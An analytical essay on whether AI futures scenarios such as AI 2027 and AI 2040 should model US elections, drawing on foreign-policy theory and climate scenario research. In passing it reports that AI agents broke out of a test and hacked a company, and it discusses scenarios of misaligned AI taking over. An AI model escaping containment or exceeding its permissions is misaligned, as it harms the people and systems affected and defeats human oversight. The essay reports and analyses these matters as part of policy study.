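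A defender of the usual axes can reply that anyone who replaces China's strategy with an American election has to show that the election would change more of the decisions at stake. That is fair, and the case for keeping China's strategy as an axis should meet the same standard.

The doubling is also a worst case. A tenth parameter for the next presidential election would have raised CFG's 512 combinations to 1,024, but CFG could still have grouped them into about ten stories. Planners can also limit the split to worlds where the election matters. If Sullivan and Feldman divided World One and World Two by the winner's attitude to restraint agreements, and left the other six alone, they would have ten worlds instead of sixteen.

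Hua and Belfield used a method that takes even less work. Their five parameters have 3, 3, 3, 3 and 6 values, which make 486 possible combinations. They assessed competition law against one parameter at a time, so they had 18 cases to consider, one for each value. Adding a political parameter with two values would raise the number of cases to 20, while the number of combinations would double to 972.

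Checking variables separately saves work but misses what Convergence Analysis calls combination effects. Its example is that someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but prefer five if alignment turns out to be easy. Politics probably has many such effects. A government hostile to regulation may do little harm if AI progresses slowly but a great deal if it speeds up.

### Handing the combinations to a computer

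Some researchers replace the small grid with computer analysis, which can handle far more futures than a workshop can, so that they don't have to leave out variables or combinations. Convergence Analysis describes work by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 parameters, with 47 possible values in total, produce 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues asked experts to forecast each parameter, then used a computational form of morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the forecasts. The result is still four scenarios, but they come from a much larger set of combinations than two axes could provide.

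Analysts can also keep the many futures instead of condensing them. They model how the parameters affect one another, run each strategy through thousands of combinations, and look for what the failures have in common. The institute might find that the computing centre fails mainly where a hostile party wins and the price of chips falls, without having to guess in advance that those two variables belonged on the axes.

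Electoral variables are difficult to write into a model. Convergence Analysis points out that the scenarios from Kilian and colleagues are only as predictive as the expert forecasts behind them. It calls a different approach by Clarke and colleagues, which maps how 26 parameters influence the chance of catastrophe, relatively fragile because so much has to be right from the start. Adding an election means estimating how each possible winner would change export controls, safety budgets and the chance of a treaty. Those estimates would be rough, but modellers already include estimates of alignment difficulty that are also rough.

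A scenario exercise with many parameters can still leave out politics. The 14 parameters that Kilian and colleagues chose include race dynamics, international governance, corporate governance and the region that leads in AI, but not an election, a governing party or a political ideology. Adding one two-valued parameter would have doubled the total from about 15 million combinations to about 30 million, which a computer could still sort without much difficulty.

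## Politics treated as a consequence of AI progress

It is harder to leave an election out of a dated story than out of a grid of scenarios. The AI Futures Project, the American research group behind *AI 2027*, has published two long scenarios that run through the US presidential election of November 2028. In both, AI transforms the campaign, but who wins has little effect on what happens to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, expects AI to become so important that it overwhelms everything else, including party politics. If he is right, leaving out the winner does little to weaken a scenario.

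### The president and the voters in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027 while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using a model that may be misaligned. Humanity loses control if they race on and keeps it if they slow down.

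The president has more influence than any other elected politician in the story. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, he authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project. In the slowdown ending he uses the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to move computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain. Both decisions change the course of AI, but "AI 2027" doesn't attribute either to his party or his convictions. Presumably a president of the other party would have done the same.

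The approval ratings are for OpenBrain, and in 2027 more Americans disapprove of the company than approve. After a leak reveals that the model may be misaligned, public anger helps push the government into closer oversight, which leads to the committee. Voters have no part in the committee's later choice, which determines the rest of the story.

The vice president matters mainly as a candidate. In the slowdown ending, he runs for president in 2028. In the spring, voters are angry about lost jobs and concentrated power, and they prefer the opposition. By the autumn, the economy is booming, the United States and China have reached a deal, and he wins easily. AI decides the election by shifting the polls, but the winner comes from the administration that made the deal and has no reason to undo it. If the opposition had won, the scenario would have needed to cover whether the deal survived.

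Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026 that *AI 2027* is a forecast, in which he and his co-authors wrote their best guess of what would most likely happen next at each point. The scenario covers the whole world, he said, but everything else gets "steamrolled" by AI, so the history of the world becomes the history of AI. His co-author Eli Lifland says more modestly in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail.

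That qualification matters because each added detail makes a scenario less likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 70% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Writing only the most likely continuation also makes a close election look certain, because a candidate with a 45% chance of winning always loses. The same happens with close technical questions, so this effect isn't specific to politics. The one exception is the committee's decision, for which the scenario has two endings.

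### Five plans and an unnamed winner

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives the election a much larger part. The launch post, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 without intervention, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

Ryuta Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's summary, lists the yearly chapters. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. In the 2028 chapter, "AI on the Ballot", data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the election. The candidates and the sitting president argue over a flowchart of policies. Its first question is whether America should race through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve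 themselves, faster than China can.

The answers lead to five main plans, and a supplement to the scenario adds a sixth, C+. Hamamoto reproduces the authors' estimates for them.

| Plan | What the United States does | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | Agrees with China to slow down, with inspections and open research | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
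| B, sabotage | Sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | Buys time through regulation at home and measures such as export controls | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C, burn the lead | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety, without regulation | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D, race | Continues at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |
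| S, shutdown | Halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years | Counted under "other" | No estimate | No estimate |

The odds are ranges spanning the estimates of five of the authors. Lifland made the estimates in the last two columns, assuming the government attempts each plan starting in early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario leaves the election winner ambiguous. The winner carries out the policy they argued for in the debates. In 2029 the new president calls for an end to the race and proposes cooperation, and China accepts. An appendix describes what would happen under the other plans.

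On the five-step scale, the election is an event and the policy is a branch point. Ideology falls somewhere between the two. The candidates disagree on ideological questions about technology and China, but the scenario doesn't link their positions to parties or discuss which party's voters would accept them. It describes the consequences of a president choosing sabotage without explaining what kind of president would do so.

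Plan A holds the two countries to different standards of realism. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. The scenario therefore develops China's motives carefully. Beijing, like Washington, fears social disruption and loss of control, and because it is behind, an enforced tie would suit it. In America, a series of alarming AI events convinces the government that the situation is out of hand.

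Later in the story, AI also improves the political system's ability to use AI well. Alexander admits that a reader might doubt whether Washington would have the will to solve its problems in the 2030s, even if the technology allowed it. In the scenario, voters, politicians and journalists come to trust new AI forecasters and advisers, which revive a "sclerotic" political system. This may happen, but the advisers would have to win the trust of both parties. If each party trusted only its own advisers, the scenario's optimism about politics would not be justified.

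Domestic politics constrains the scenario in one place. The government pays every American adult a dividend from AI, which Hamamoto puts at $45,000 in 2032, while people abroad receive an average of $1,200. The scenario calls this gap "a concession to political reality". So it assumes that American voters would resist sharing the money equally with foreigners, yet it lets a president share research and inspections with China.

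### Politics as a single quantity

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had already simplified politics in another way. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) orders the plans by how much political will exists to deal with the danger. In Plan A, there is enough will for countries to reach a strong international agreement and slow AI development for years. In Plan B, there is less, but the US government makes it a priority to gain time for American companies. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. In Plan D, only a small group inside the company takes the risk seriously, and it has few resources to address it.

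This is a useful way for a safety researcher to plan, because it shows what work to prepare for each level of support without having to predict an election. A researcher who expects to be in a small group inside a reluctant company needs techniques that require few resources, whichever party's policies led to that situation.

Reducing politics to a single score for political will works if governments with equal will make similar choices, but they may not. Suppose two presidents are each willing to accept a 2% fall in national income to reduce the danger from AI. One distrusts treaties and chooses to sabotage China's programme, while the other distrusts military action and chooses inspections. They have the same score for political will, but the first has chosen the *AI 2040* version of Plan B and the second has chosen Plan A. A single score also leaves out how long political will lasts.

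### Why any government might respond alike

The argument for ignoring the winner is that AI's effects on jobs, wealth and security will soon be too large for any government to neglect, and that governments facing the same large effects will do roughly the same things. As those effects grow, knowing who won adds less and less to a forecast of policy based on the state of AI. Policy would follow from AI much as the flood at Benares followed from rain upstream in Wack's example. This goes further than CFG's reason for cutting the 2024 election, because it implies that the winner hardly affects policy.

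The first step has decent support. Kokotajlo points out that even if the present exponential trends slow, AI companies could be the world's largest by 2028 and spend more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that AI policy, which played no part in the 2024 election, will be the most important issue in 2028. It also predicts that the disruption will create pressure which the present lack of regulation "cannot withstand". Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) expects anti-AI candidates in both parties.

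Emergencies also give the second step some support. When Covid-19 arrived in spring 2020, European governments of the left and right closed schools and shops and paid people to stay at home, which would have been hard to predict from their manifestos. On this view, a president elected on a promise to leave AI companies alone would drop that promise after the first real disaster.

Kokotajlo's estimates have moved as the argument would predict. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The host of the Lawfare podcast noted that Kokotajlo had since raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 AI company employees asked for the government to be able to slow development. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. The actions of AI systems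 and the people who build them were enough to change his view of what the government would do, without an election in the meantime.

### Agreement that AI matters, disagreement about what to do

The second step is the weak point, as the scenario's own flowchart shows. If large effects pushed every government the same way, one plan should have nearly all the probability, because all the plans start from the same AI systems in the same year, with the same frightened public. Instead, the flowchart divides the probability among five plans, and even the most likely, Plan D, gets between 25% and 50%. Part of that spread must reflect uncertainty about AI itself, but the candidates in the story face identical facts and still argue for different plans.

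Lifland estimates the chance of a great future at 42% under Plan A and 10% under a race, so an election can matter even if neither candidate is likely to choose Plan A. Suppose, using invented odds, that one candidate has a 20% chance of adopting Plan A and the other a 5% chance, and that either would otherwise race. The chance of a great future is then 0.20 × 42% + 0.80 × 10% = 16.4% under the first candidate and 0.05 × 42% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.6% under the second, a difference of almost five percentage points.

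The pandemic supports this objection as well. By the summer of 2020, Republican and Democratic governors of American states were already setting different policies on masks and reopening, although they faced the same virus. A sudden shock may produce agreement for a few months, but *AI 2040* requires it to last a decade.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, expects AI to make party conflict worse. He consulted part-time on *AI 2040*, and the AI Futures Project paid him to write up his remaining criticisms for the launch. He thinks Republicans who remember a decade of social media censorship will fear the same from AI, while Democrats will fear the power of technology entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. He expects more capable AI to strengthen both fears, especially if individual companies become attached to one party.

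Ngo accepts that AI pushes governments in one direction to some extent, but he has a different account of the cause and the result. He thinks leaders in both the United States and China will become cautious because they will worry more about the domestic balance of power than about the other country. He notes that civil rights and Vietnam divided America even at the height of the Cold War. Two parties that want to restrain AI for opposite reasons may agree to slow it down and then fight over who controls it. A Republican law might forbid AI companies to suppress conservative opinions, and a Democratic one might break the companies up, but a scale that runs from racing to shutdown has no place for either law.

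Electoral competition could also produce policies that no expert recommends. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes the scenario's line that both candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", and asks why neither proposes that the government take over the AI companies. The reader argues that the simplest idea wins when candidates compete to sound toughest, and notes that America once banned alcohol. The scenario does include a similar policy in its Plan B, where the government merges the main American laboratories into one project under the president. But that merger serves the contest with China, while the reader thinks a candidate might promise a takeover because voters dislike the companies.

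*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* predicts that both nominees will adopt cautious language about AI by default, so the real choice will come in the primaries, which are open in both parties. As evidence, it cites *AI 2040*, a scenario whose dates put much of the danger in the presidential term that starts in 2029. Kokotajlo expects events to move somewhat faster. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing an interview with him, give his median date for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, a few weeks before the winner takes office. Either timetable gives someone who believes it more reason to care who wins.

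Even if both nominees supported the same plan, they might not be equally able to carry it out. Richard Nixon could open relations with China in 1972 partly because nobody could call him soft on communism. A president with a hawkish record might similarly persuade senators to approve an AI treaty that they would reject if a dovish president proposed it.

### From a mandate to a lasting deal

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to what happens after the election in the scenario. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a stress test of its policy. Friedman argues that a stress test can't simply "stipulate the political transformation" on which the policy depends. A new president in the story reorganises data centres, directs private laboratories and commits the country to years of inspections, but Friedman writes that "an election mandate is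 not an administrative apparatus". In practice, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

Much of Friedman's criticism concerns China and could stand even if America had no elections. He doubts that either side would accept the distribution of power in Plan A, because the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to make. But his point about whether an agreement would last applies directly to party politics. Inspectors can find out whether a country is breaking an agreement, but they can't give its next government a reason to keep it. He would start with narrow obligations and "domestic legislation capable of surviving leadership turnover".

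*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the *AI 2040* team, cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Friedman gives the figure as roughly 48%. The team puts the odds that governments adopt Plan A at 3–15%. If the breakdown estimate applies to Plan A, the chance that governments adopt it and keep it largely intact for ten years is about half the chance of adoption, or 1.5–7.5%.

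Both works give the risk as one total, which could hide quite different patterns. A 50% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 7% a year. But a deal that begins in 2029 will pass through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If all the risk came equally from those two elections, each would carry a 29% chance of ending or damaging the deal, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The real pattern is surely somewhere in between, but a negotiator can't tell from the total alone where to put the effort. If the risk were spread evenly, the negotiator would need to monitor the deal steadily. If it came from the elections, the negotiator would need to win over the opposition before November 2032.

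The proposed response to the risk is mostly engineering. Plan A would put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that if the deal failed, each side would destroy its own machines to keep the other from seizing them, and neither could race ahead with the computing power built up under the deal. Kokotajlo's example of a failure is a conflict over Taiwan. Alexander adds that arms-control agreements tend to lapse, so the two countries should finish what they want to do within a decade or two. One of his examples is the nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says "barely made it two years". The United States left it under a different president from the one who had negotiated it. This approach treats politics as a hazard that grows with time, and the plan is to finish before it does too much damage.

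### What a recommendation has to show

Someone who forecasts that America will sign a treaty in 2029 has to say how likely the necessary political conditions are. Recommending the treaty doesn't require this, just as a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without estimating whether the patient will. This answers part of Friedman's complaint, since Kokotajlo openly says that the authors assume the government does what they recommend. Their test, which they call scenario scrutiny, starts from that assumption. Many plans stop making sense when someone writes out how they would work in practice, and the test is meant to show whether theirs does.

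The protection covers only the decision to adopt the plan. According to Hamamoto, the authors recommend carrying out Plan A but present the effects that follow as predictions. One of those effects is how long the deal lasts, so the deal's politics need a probability, and the authors give one. *AI 2027* has a wider obligation because it presented the vice president's victory as part of a forecast. A reader may fairly ask what odds it gave him and what would have followed if he had lost.

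Ngo thinks *AI 2040* blurs the line between prediction and aspiration, because it is really an optimistic forecast. Readers can't tell whether the authors included something because it is desirable or because they thought nothing better was politically possible. He advised them to remove every date after the deal, since the pace from then on should depend on things nobody can predict, including "what citizens vote for". They kept the dates and put one in the title. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz also lists the mixture of prediction and aspiration among the common objections to the scenario.

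The probability that a plan will be adopted can also be useful to someone recommending it, although a low probability doesn't prove the plan is bad. Advocates need to know how much their efforts could raise that probability. Lifland estimates that replacing Plan D with Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 32 percentage points, while replacing it with domestic regulation (C+) raises it by 15. A campaign for regulation would therefore have to raise the probability of adoption about twice as much as a campaign for Plan A to do as much good. Whether it could depends on which parties and committees would support each plan.

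In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one defender of Plan A concedes that governments might start the plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but asks whether that isn't also an argument against the other plans. It often is, but it counts less against measures that are easy to reverse, which is why Friedman prefers to begin with limited inspections. Alexander borrows another defence from the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change comes only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. On that view, it makes sense to publish a plan before any party would adopt it.

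Kokotajlo partly accepts Ngo's criticism. He told Lawfare that the team wrote so much about a race with China because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms, and the team wanted to start from their view. Ngo would rather challenge the idea of a race, and Kokotajlo says that "maybe he's right". Kokotajlo may also regret the order of events. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China, but he now thinks serious domestic regulation would realistically come first, because it might be easier to achieve, has support of its own, and would make a deal more likely. The team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026.

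He would also like policymakers to test plans for superintelligence with war games in which one player tries to break the plan. His example is the Japanese rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result, and the real American fleet then did much the same. In a war game of Plan A, one player could be the opposition party, campaigning in 2032 on a promise to leave the deal.

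Putting regulation first would have a similar effect on the scenario. The Transparency Act of 2027 can pass without much explanation because it changes little. A law strong enough to slow the leading companies would need votes in both houses of Congress and a president willing to sign it, and the authors would have to decide who had won those elections.

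## Time horizons and governments as fixed actors

Writers who don't want to name the winner of an election can often avoid it by choosing a suitable time horizon. A short exercise contains too few elections to matter, so they assume that today's government will still be in office at the end. A long one contains many, so they treat "the United States" or "China" as a single actor and assume that changes of party will average out. Either assumption can be reasonable, but most AI exercises that give dates cover between four and fifteen years, which is long enough for a government to lose office and too short for changes of party to average out.

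Even a short exercise can span a US election. Americans elect a president every four years and a new House of Representatives every two, so an eighteen-month exercise that starts on a random date has a 37.5% chance of including a presidential election and a 75% chance of including a congressional one. *AI 2027*, however, places its decisive choice in October 2027, within the presidential term that began in January 2025, so it could identify which administration would face the choice without predicting the result of an election.

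Even if a scenario has the right election dates, the government may change between them. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022 without a general election, and the second one's economic programme collapsed within weeks.

### Allison's chess players

The long-horizon assumption comes from the study of foreign policy, where the political scientist Graham Allison gave the standard account of it. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) asks why the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962, after the Soviet Union had begun installing missiles there. He gives three answers, each based on a different model of how governments decide.

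In Model I, the rational policy model, the nation is a single actor with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. An analyst explains an action by finding a goal that makes it a sensible choice. Allison's example is a study by RAND specialists Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush of why Moscow sent the missiles. They considered whether Moscow was testing American intentions but rejected the idea because the Soviets were also installing longer-range missiles that cost more and were easier to spot. Treating a state as a person can therefore produce arguments that evidence can refute.

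Model II replaces the person with large organisations that follow routines. Apparent national choices are the output of armies and ministries doing roughly what they did before. In Model III, the action results from bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power.

Allison compares the three models to ways of explaining a chess game shown on a screen that displays only the moves. Most people would assume that one player was moving the pieces to win. After several games, a careful observer might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations was moving them, each by its own routine. Or, if black lost a knight for no gain and the loss left black's rook as the main guard of the king's side, the observer might conclude that several players were bargaining over the moves.

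An American ban on selling advanced chips to China would have a different explanation under each model. Under Model I, the United States imposes the ban because it wants to stay ahead. Under Model II, the government produces a licence rule because the Commerce Department already has a system for licensing exports. Under Model III, officials worried about China's army win an argument with officials worried about chipmakers' sales. Models II and III look inside the executive branch, but none of the three explanations includes voters, so an exercise could adopt either model and still leave out elections.

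Allison recognises that Model I is a useful shorthand, and most AI exercises would struggle without some version of it. The averaging assumption goes further and treats a government as the same single actor over time. Allison finds this assumption in the work of Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international relations, who thought that a rational outline gave a country's foreign policy great continuity "regardless of the different motives, preferences, and intellectual and moral qualities of successive statesmen".

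American policy towards the Soviet Union gives Morgenthau some support. Containment began under Harry Truman and was still recognisable under Ronald Reagan, after the presidency had changed party five times. Allison's alternatives have also had critics. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the 1999 edition of the book on the three models neither explains the crisis nor repairs the conceptual problems of the original. This criticism concerns how well the models explain events, so Allison could be wrong about the blockade and still be right that analysts habitually write about states as people.

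### Putnam's second table

The political scientist Robert Putnam proposed the standard alternative to the unitary-actor model, one that includes elections, in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He objects to theories that derive a state's interests entirely from its position in the world, and calls some of them a "unitary-actor model run amok". He also criticises a milder approach that explains foreign policy by how strong a state is relative to its society. That strength barely changes from year to year, so it can explain differences only over decades or centuries. He argues that a better account has to include parties, interest groups, legislators, public opinion and elections.

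Putnam describes each leader as negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with party figures, legislators, government agencies and interest groups from the leader's own country. A move that makes sense at one table may be disastrous at the other, and a leader who fails at the domestic table can lose office.

His main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1% of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to stop holding down domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Within each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other countries were asking for, but was losing the argument at home until the summit gave it enough help to win. Treating West Germany as a single actor would have missed this, because officials within its government wanted opposite things.

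The American part of the bargain was also timed around an election. President Jimmy Carter chose to decontrol oil prices gradually, finishing in October 1981, so his advisers were able to get the most unpopular stage postponed until after the November 1980 vote. Carter lost, and the promise survived the change of party only because Reagan already favoured free markets. He lifted the remaining controls within days of taking office.

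Putnam's central concept is the win-set, meaning all the agreements that would get enough support at home. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap. A smaller win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say the legislature would reject anything more generous. During talks over the Panama Canal, American officials kept reminding Panama that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty.

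Treating a government as a single actor can hide the effect of an election. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a pause in training the most powerful AI models. China will accept any pause of six months or more, since a shorter one wouldn't justify letting inspectors into its data centres. One American party would support a pause of up to twelve months, and the other up to three. The two countries can then agree on a pause of six to twelve months if the first party is in office, but can't reach any agreement if the second is. A planner who averages the two parties' limits gets an American limit of seven and a half months, and wrongly concludes that a pause of six or seven months is possible whoever wins.

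Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep the promise but cannot win the domestic support it requires. He reports that between 1985 and 1987, German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they feared that the Reagan administration could not cut the budget deficit, however sincerely it promised to.

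A new president's withdrawal from a predecessor's treaty is hard to classify as either voluntary or involuntary. The successor chooses to leave, but the president who signed the treaty could not prevent it. Dave Friedman's objection to the decade-long treaty in *AI 2040* concerns this kind of failure, which inspections cannot prevent.

The range of agreements that can win domestic approval (the win-set) may depend on the president as well as the party, as Nixon's opening to China suggests. But *The Ratification Premium* (2018), a study of arms control, concludes that dovish presidents can partly overcome their disadvantage in winning approval, for example by making deals with other political elites.

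China has no competitive national elections, but it isn't a unitary actor either. Putnam defines ratification as any process that a government needs to endorse or carry out an agreement. In 1930, for instance, the Japanese military claimed a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Chinese ministries, the army and the Communist Party's leading figures could have a similar influence on an AI treaty. Xi Jinping will be 86 at the start of 2040, so a scenario that runs until then and treats China as a constant actor probably assumes that his successor will want the same things.

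### Three elections before 2040

Three US presidential elections fall between October 2026 and the start of 2040, in 2028, 2032 and 2036. If the governing party wins each one with probability p, and the results are independent, it stays in office throughout with probability p³. At p = 0.5 this is 12.5%, and at p = 0.6 it is 21.6%.

| Exercise runs from October 2026 to | Presidential elections | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
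|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| End of 2034 | 2 | 25% | 36% | 49% |
| Start of 2040 | 3 | 12.5% | 21.6% | 34.3% |

The governing party would need about a 79% chance of winning each election to have an even chance of keeping control until 2040. Few forecasters would give either American party those odds for even one election that is years away.

The model does not distinguish between a sitting president and a new candidate. From 1952 to 2024, the governing party won seven of the eleven elections in which the sitting president stood, but only one of the eight in which someone else did. Donald Trump cannot be elected again in 2028. If the Republicans win that year, their new president could stand in 2032 but not normally in 2036. If the party's chances were 40% in 2028, 60% in 2032 and 40% in 2036, it would have a 9.6% chance of winning all three elections, even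 though 40% is far above the one-in-eight record for new candidates. No governing party has kept the presidency in three consecutive elections since the Democrats in 1940, 1944 and 1948.

The chance of continuous AI policy could be higher or lower than the 12.5% chance of continuous party control. It could be higher if the parties converge on AI, and lower if a party changes its position or two presidents from the same party disagree. The calculation also omits Congress, which faces seven elections before 2040.

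The same model provides the best argument for averaging across parties. If the governing party wins each election with probability 0.6, today's party has a 50.4% chance of holding the presidency at the start of 2040, counting cases where it loses power and regains it. Knowing who governs now barely helps a planner predict who will govern then, so it may seem sensible to describe a typical American government instead of tracking parties.

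A typical government is a better substitute for the actual ones when the exercise covers many terms. If two parties had even odds in every presidential election, each would win between 8 and 17 of the 25 elections in a century about 96% of the time, so their shares of power would be moderately similar. Over three terms, there is a 25% chance that one party would win them all, and otherwise the split would be two to one.

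### Decisions that a later government cannot undo

Averaging also assumes that one government can make up for another. This is roughly true of some spending. If one party gives a research programme $100 million a year and the other gives it $50 million, the total over several decades will be close to that from a steady $75 million a year, though the programme will lose staff with each cut.

This does not hold for decisions that a later government cannot reverse. Once a company has published the weights of a powerful model, no administration can recall the copies. Suppose one party would never allow the release of a particular kind of dangerous model, while the other has a 40% chance of allowing it in any term it governs. Over three terms, the chance of a release is 40% if the second party governs for one, 64% if it governs for two, and 78.4% if it governs for all three. One term carries just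 over half the risk of three terms, and two later terms under the cautious party cannot remove that risk.

The timing of the decision can matter even more than the number of terms. If a government must decide in 2030 whether to let companies automate AI research, the winner of the 2028 election will make that decision, no matter how often each party is expected to govern over the century. This makes it harder to justify treating a government as a unitary actor in AI scenarios, which often contain one brief decision with permanent consequences. Averaging across parties would lose least in scenarios where AI develops gradually and governments can correct their mistakes.

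Some government decisions become hard to reverse once made. Energy policy researchers have found that an early subsidy can create an industry that lobbies to keep it, as wind power did in Texas. A temporary majority can therefore shape policy long after it has lost office. An early policy can also provoke established companies into organising against the next one. In either case, the order in which parties govern affects the result, and averaging across governments leaves that effect out.

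### How climate researchers took policy out

Climate researchers also use long-range scenarios that leave out much of politics, but they openly acknowledged the omission and gave their reasons. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe five ways that population, education, income, technology and institutions could develop during the 21st century. They range from a cooperative world that adopts sustainable development to a world of regional rivalry. All five assume that governments introduce no new climate policies and that climate change causes no damage.

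O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2013) explain in *A new scenario framework for climate change research* that this choice served "a methodological purpose". Researchers could use the same pathway to study many different policies and degrees of warming. A pathway that already contained a carbon tax would be of little use for measuring what a carbon tax does. O'Neill and colleagues accept that the resulting pathways may not be plausible futures and describe this as intentional.

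In a companion paper, Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) add policy back as a separate axis. A complete scenario combines an SSP, a level of human influence on the climate, and a set of "shared climate policy assumptions". These assumptions cover policy goals, the measures governments use, and the obstacles to implementing them. One assumption might be that a group of countries stays outside any climate agreement until a certain date. Stating these assumptions makes studies comparable, because two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions are hard to compare if one assumes a worldwide carbon market and the other assumes differing national rules.

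The line between society and policy was difficult to draw. Kriegler and colleagues sort policies by motive, asking whether a government would have adopted the policy even without climate policy. A rule requiring some electricity to come from renewable sources belongs in the SSP if the government wants energy security, but if it later tightens the rule to reduce emissions, that change belongs among the climate assumptions. Where a government has both motives, researchers have to judge case by case. Europe's existing carbon market posed another problem, because a reference world without it would have been out of date from the start. Kriegler and colleagues suggest collecting such measures in a minimal set of existing policies.

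This resembles GO-Science's "policy off" rule, but climate researchers also built a standard set of policy assumptions to combine with the background. Neither the background nor the policy assumptions specify who governs. O'Neill and colleagues list political will among the things that make emissions easier or harder to cut, but they treat it as a property of a society and don't link it to any party.

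### How researchers put some of it back

Later work has tried to add the missing politics. *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity* (Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, 2020) estimates how well countries would be governed in each SSP. It uses data from 173 countries between 1995 and 2015 to relate a World Bank index of governance to income per person, the share of people with higher education, and the gap in schooling between men and women. Because the SSPs already include projections of income and education, the paper can extend the index to 2100. It projects that 30% of the world's population would still live under weak governance in 2050 in the regional rivalry pathway, while weak governance would almost have disappeared in the sustainable one.

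Climate Analytics (2019), a research institute involved in the work, gave an example of why it was needed. The United Nations' climate panel had assumed "minimal financial, social and political barriers" when it estimated how far countries could adapt to rising seas. IIASA, an Austrian research institute that maintains extensions to the SSPs, describes governance as the main source of doubt about whether countries can carry out emissions cuts, and says scenario analyses have traditionally left it out. *Towards scenario representation of adaptive capacity* (2023) continued the work with a larger set of indicators of how well societies can adapt.

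The governance index measures how effective and honest a state's institutions are, which is much closer to state capacity than to party politics. Andrijevic and colleagues find that for rich countries such as Germany and Japan, the index stays high in every pathway and hardly differs between them. The same method would probably give the United States a high score under either party, and so miss the variable that AI exercises leave out.

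Peng and colleagues made a broader complaint in a 2021 *Nature* article, *Climate policy models need to get real about people*. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) cite it in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, where they argue that nearly all climate modelling takes the social and political causes of emissions as given. Their own model generates climate policy internally. Its public consists of supporters, opponents and neutral people, who tend to adopt the views common in their social circles and may also respond to unusual weather. Policy tightens when support is large enough. It then lowers emissions and can make clean technology cheaper, and the resulting climate in turn affects public opinion.

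Two parameters represent political institutions. "Status quo bias" sets how large a majority is needed to change policy and how slowly policy changes. "Political interest feedback" sets whether each change makes the next one easier or harder. Moore and colleagues adjusted the model to match public opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, and the effects of Sweden's carbon tax. They ran it 100,000 times to the end of the century, varying the parameters between runs, and sorted the results into five groups.

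| Group | Share of runs | Warming by the 2090s | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Few unusual parameter values |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast, and clean technology works well |
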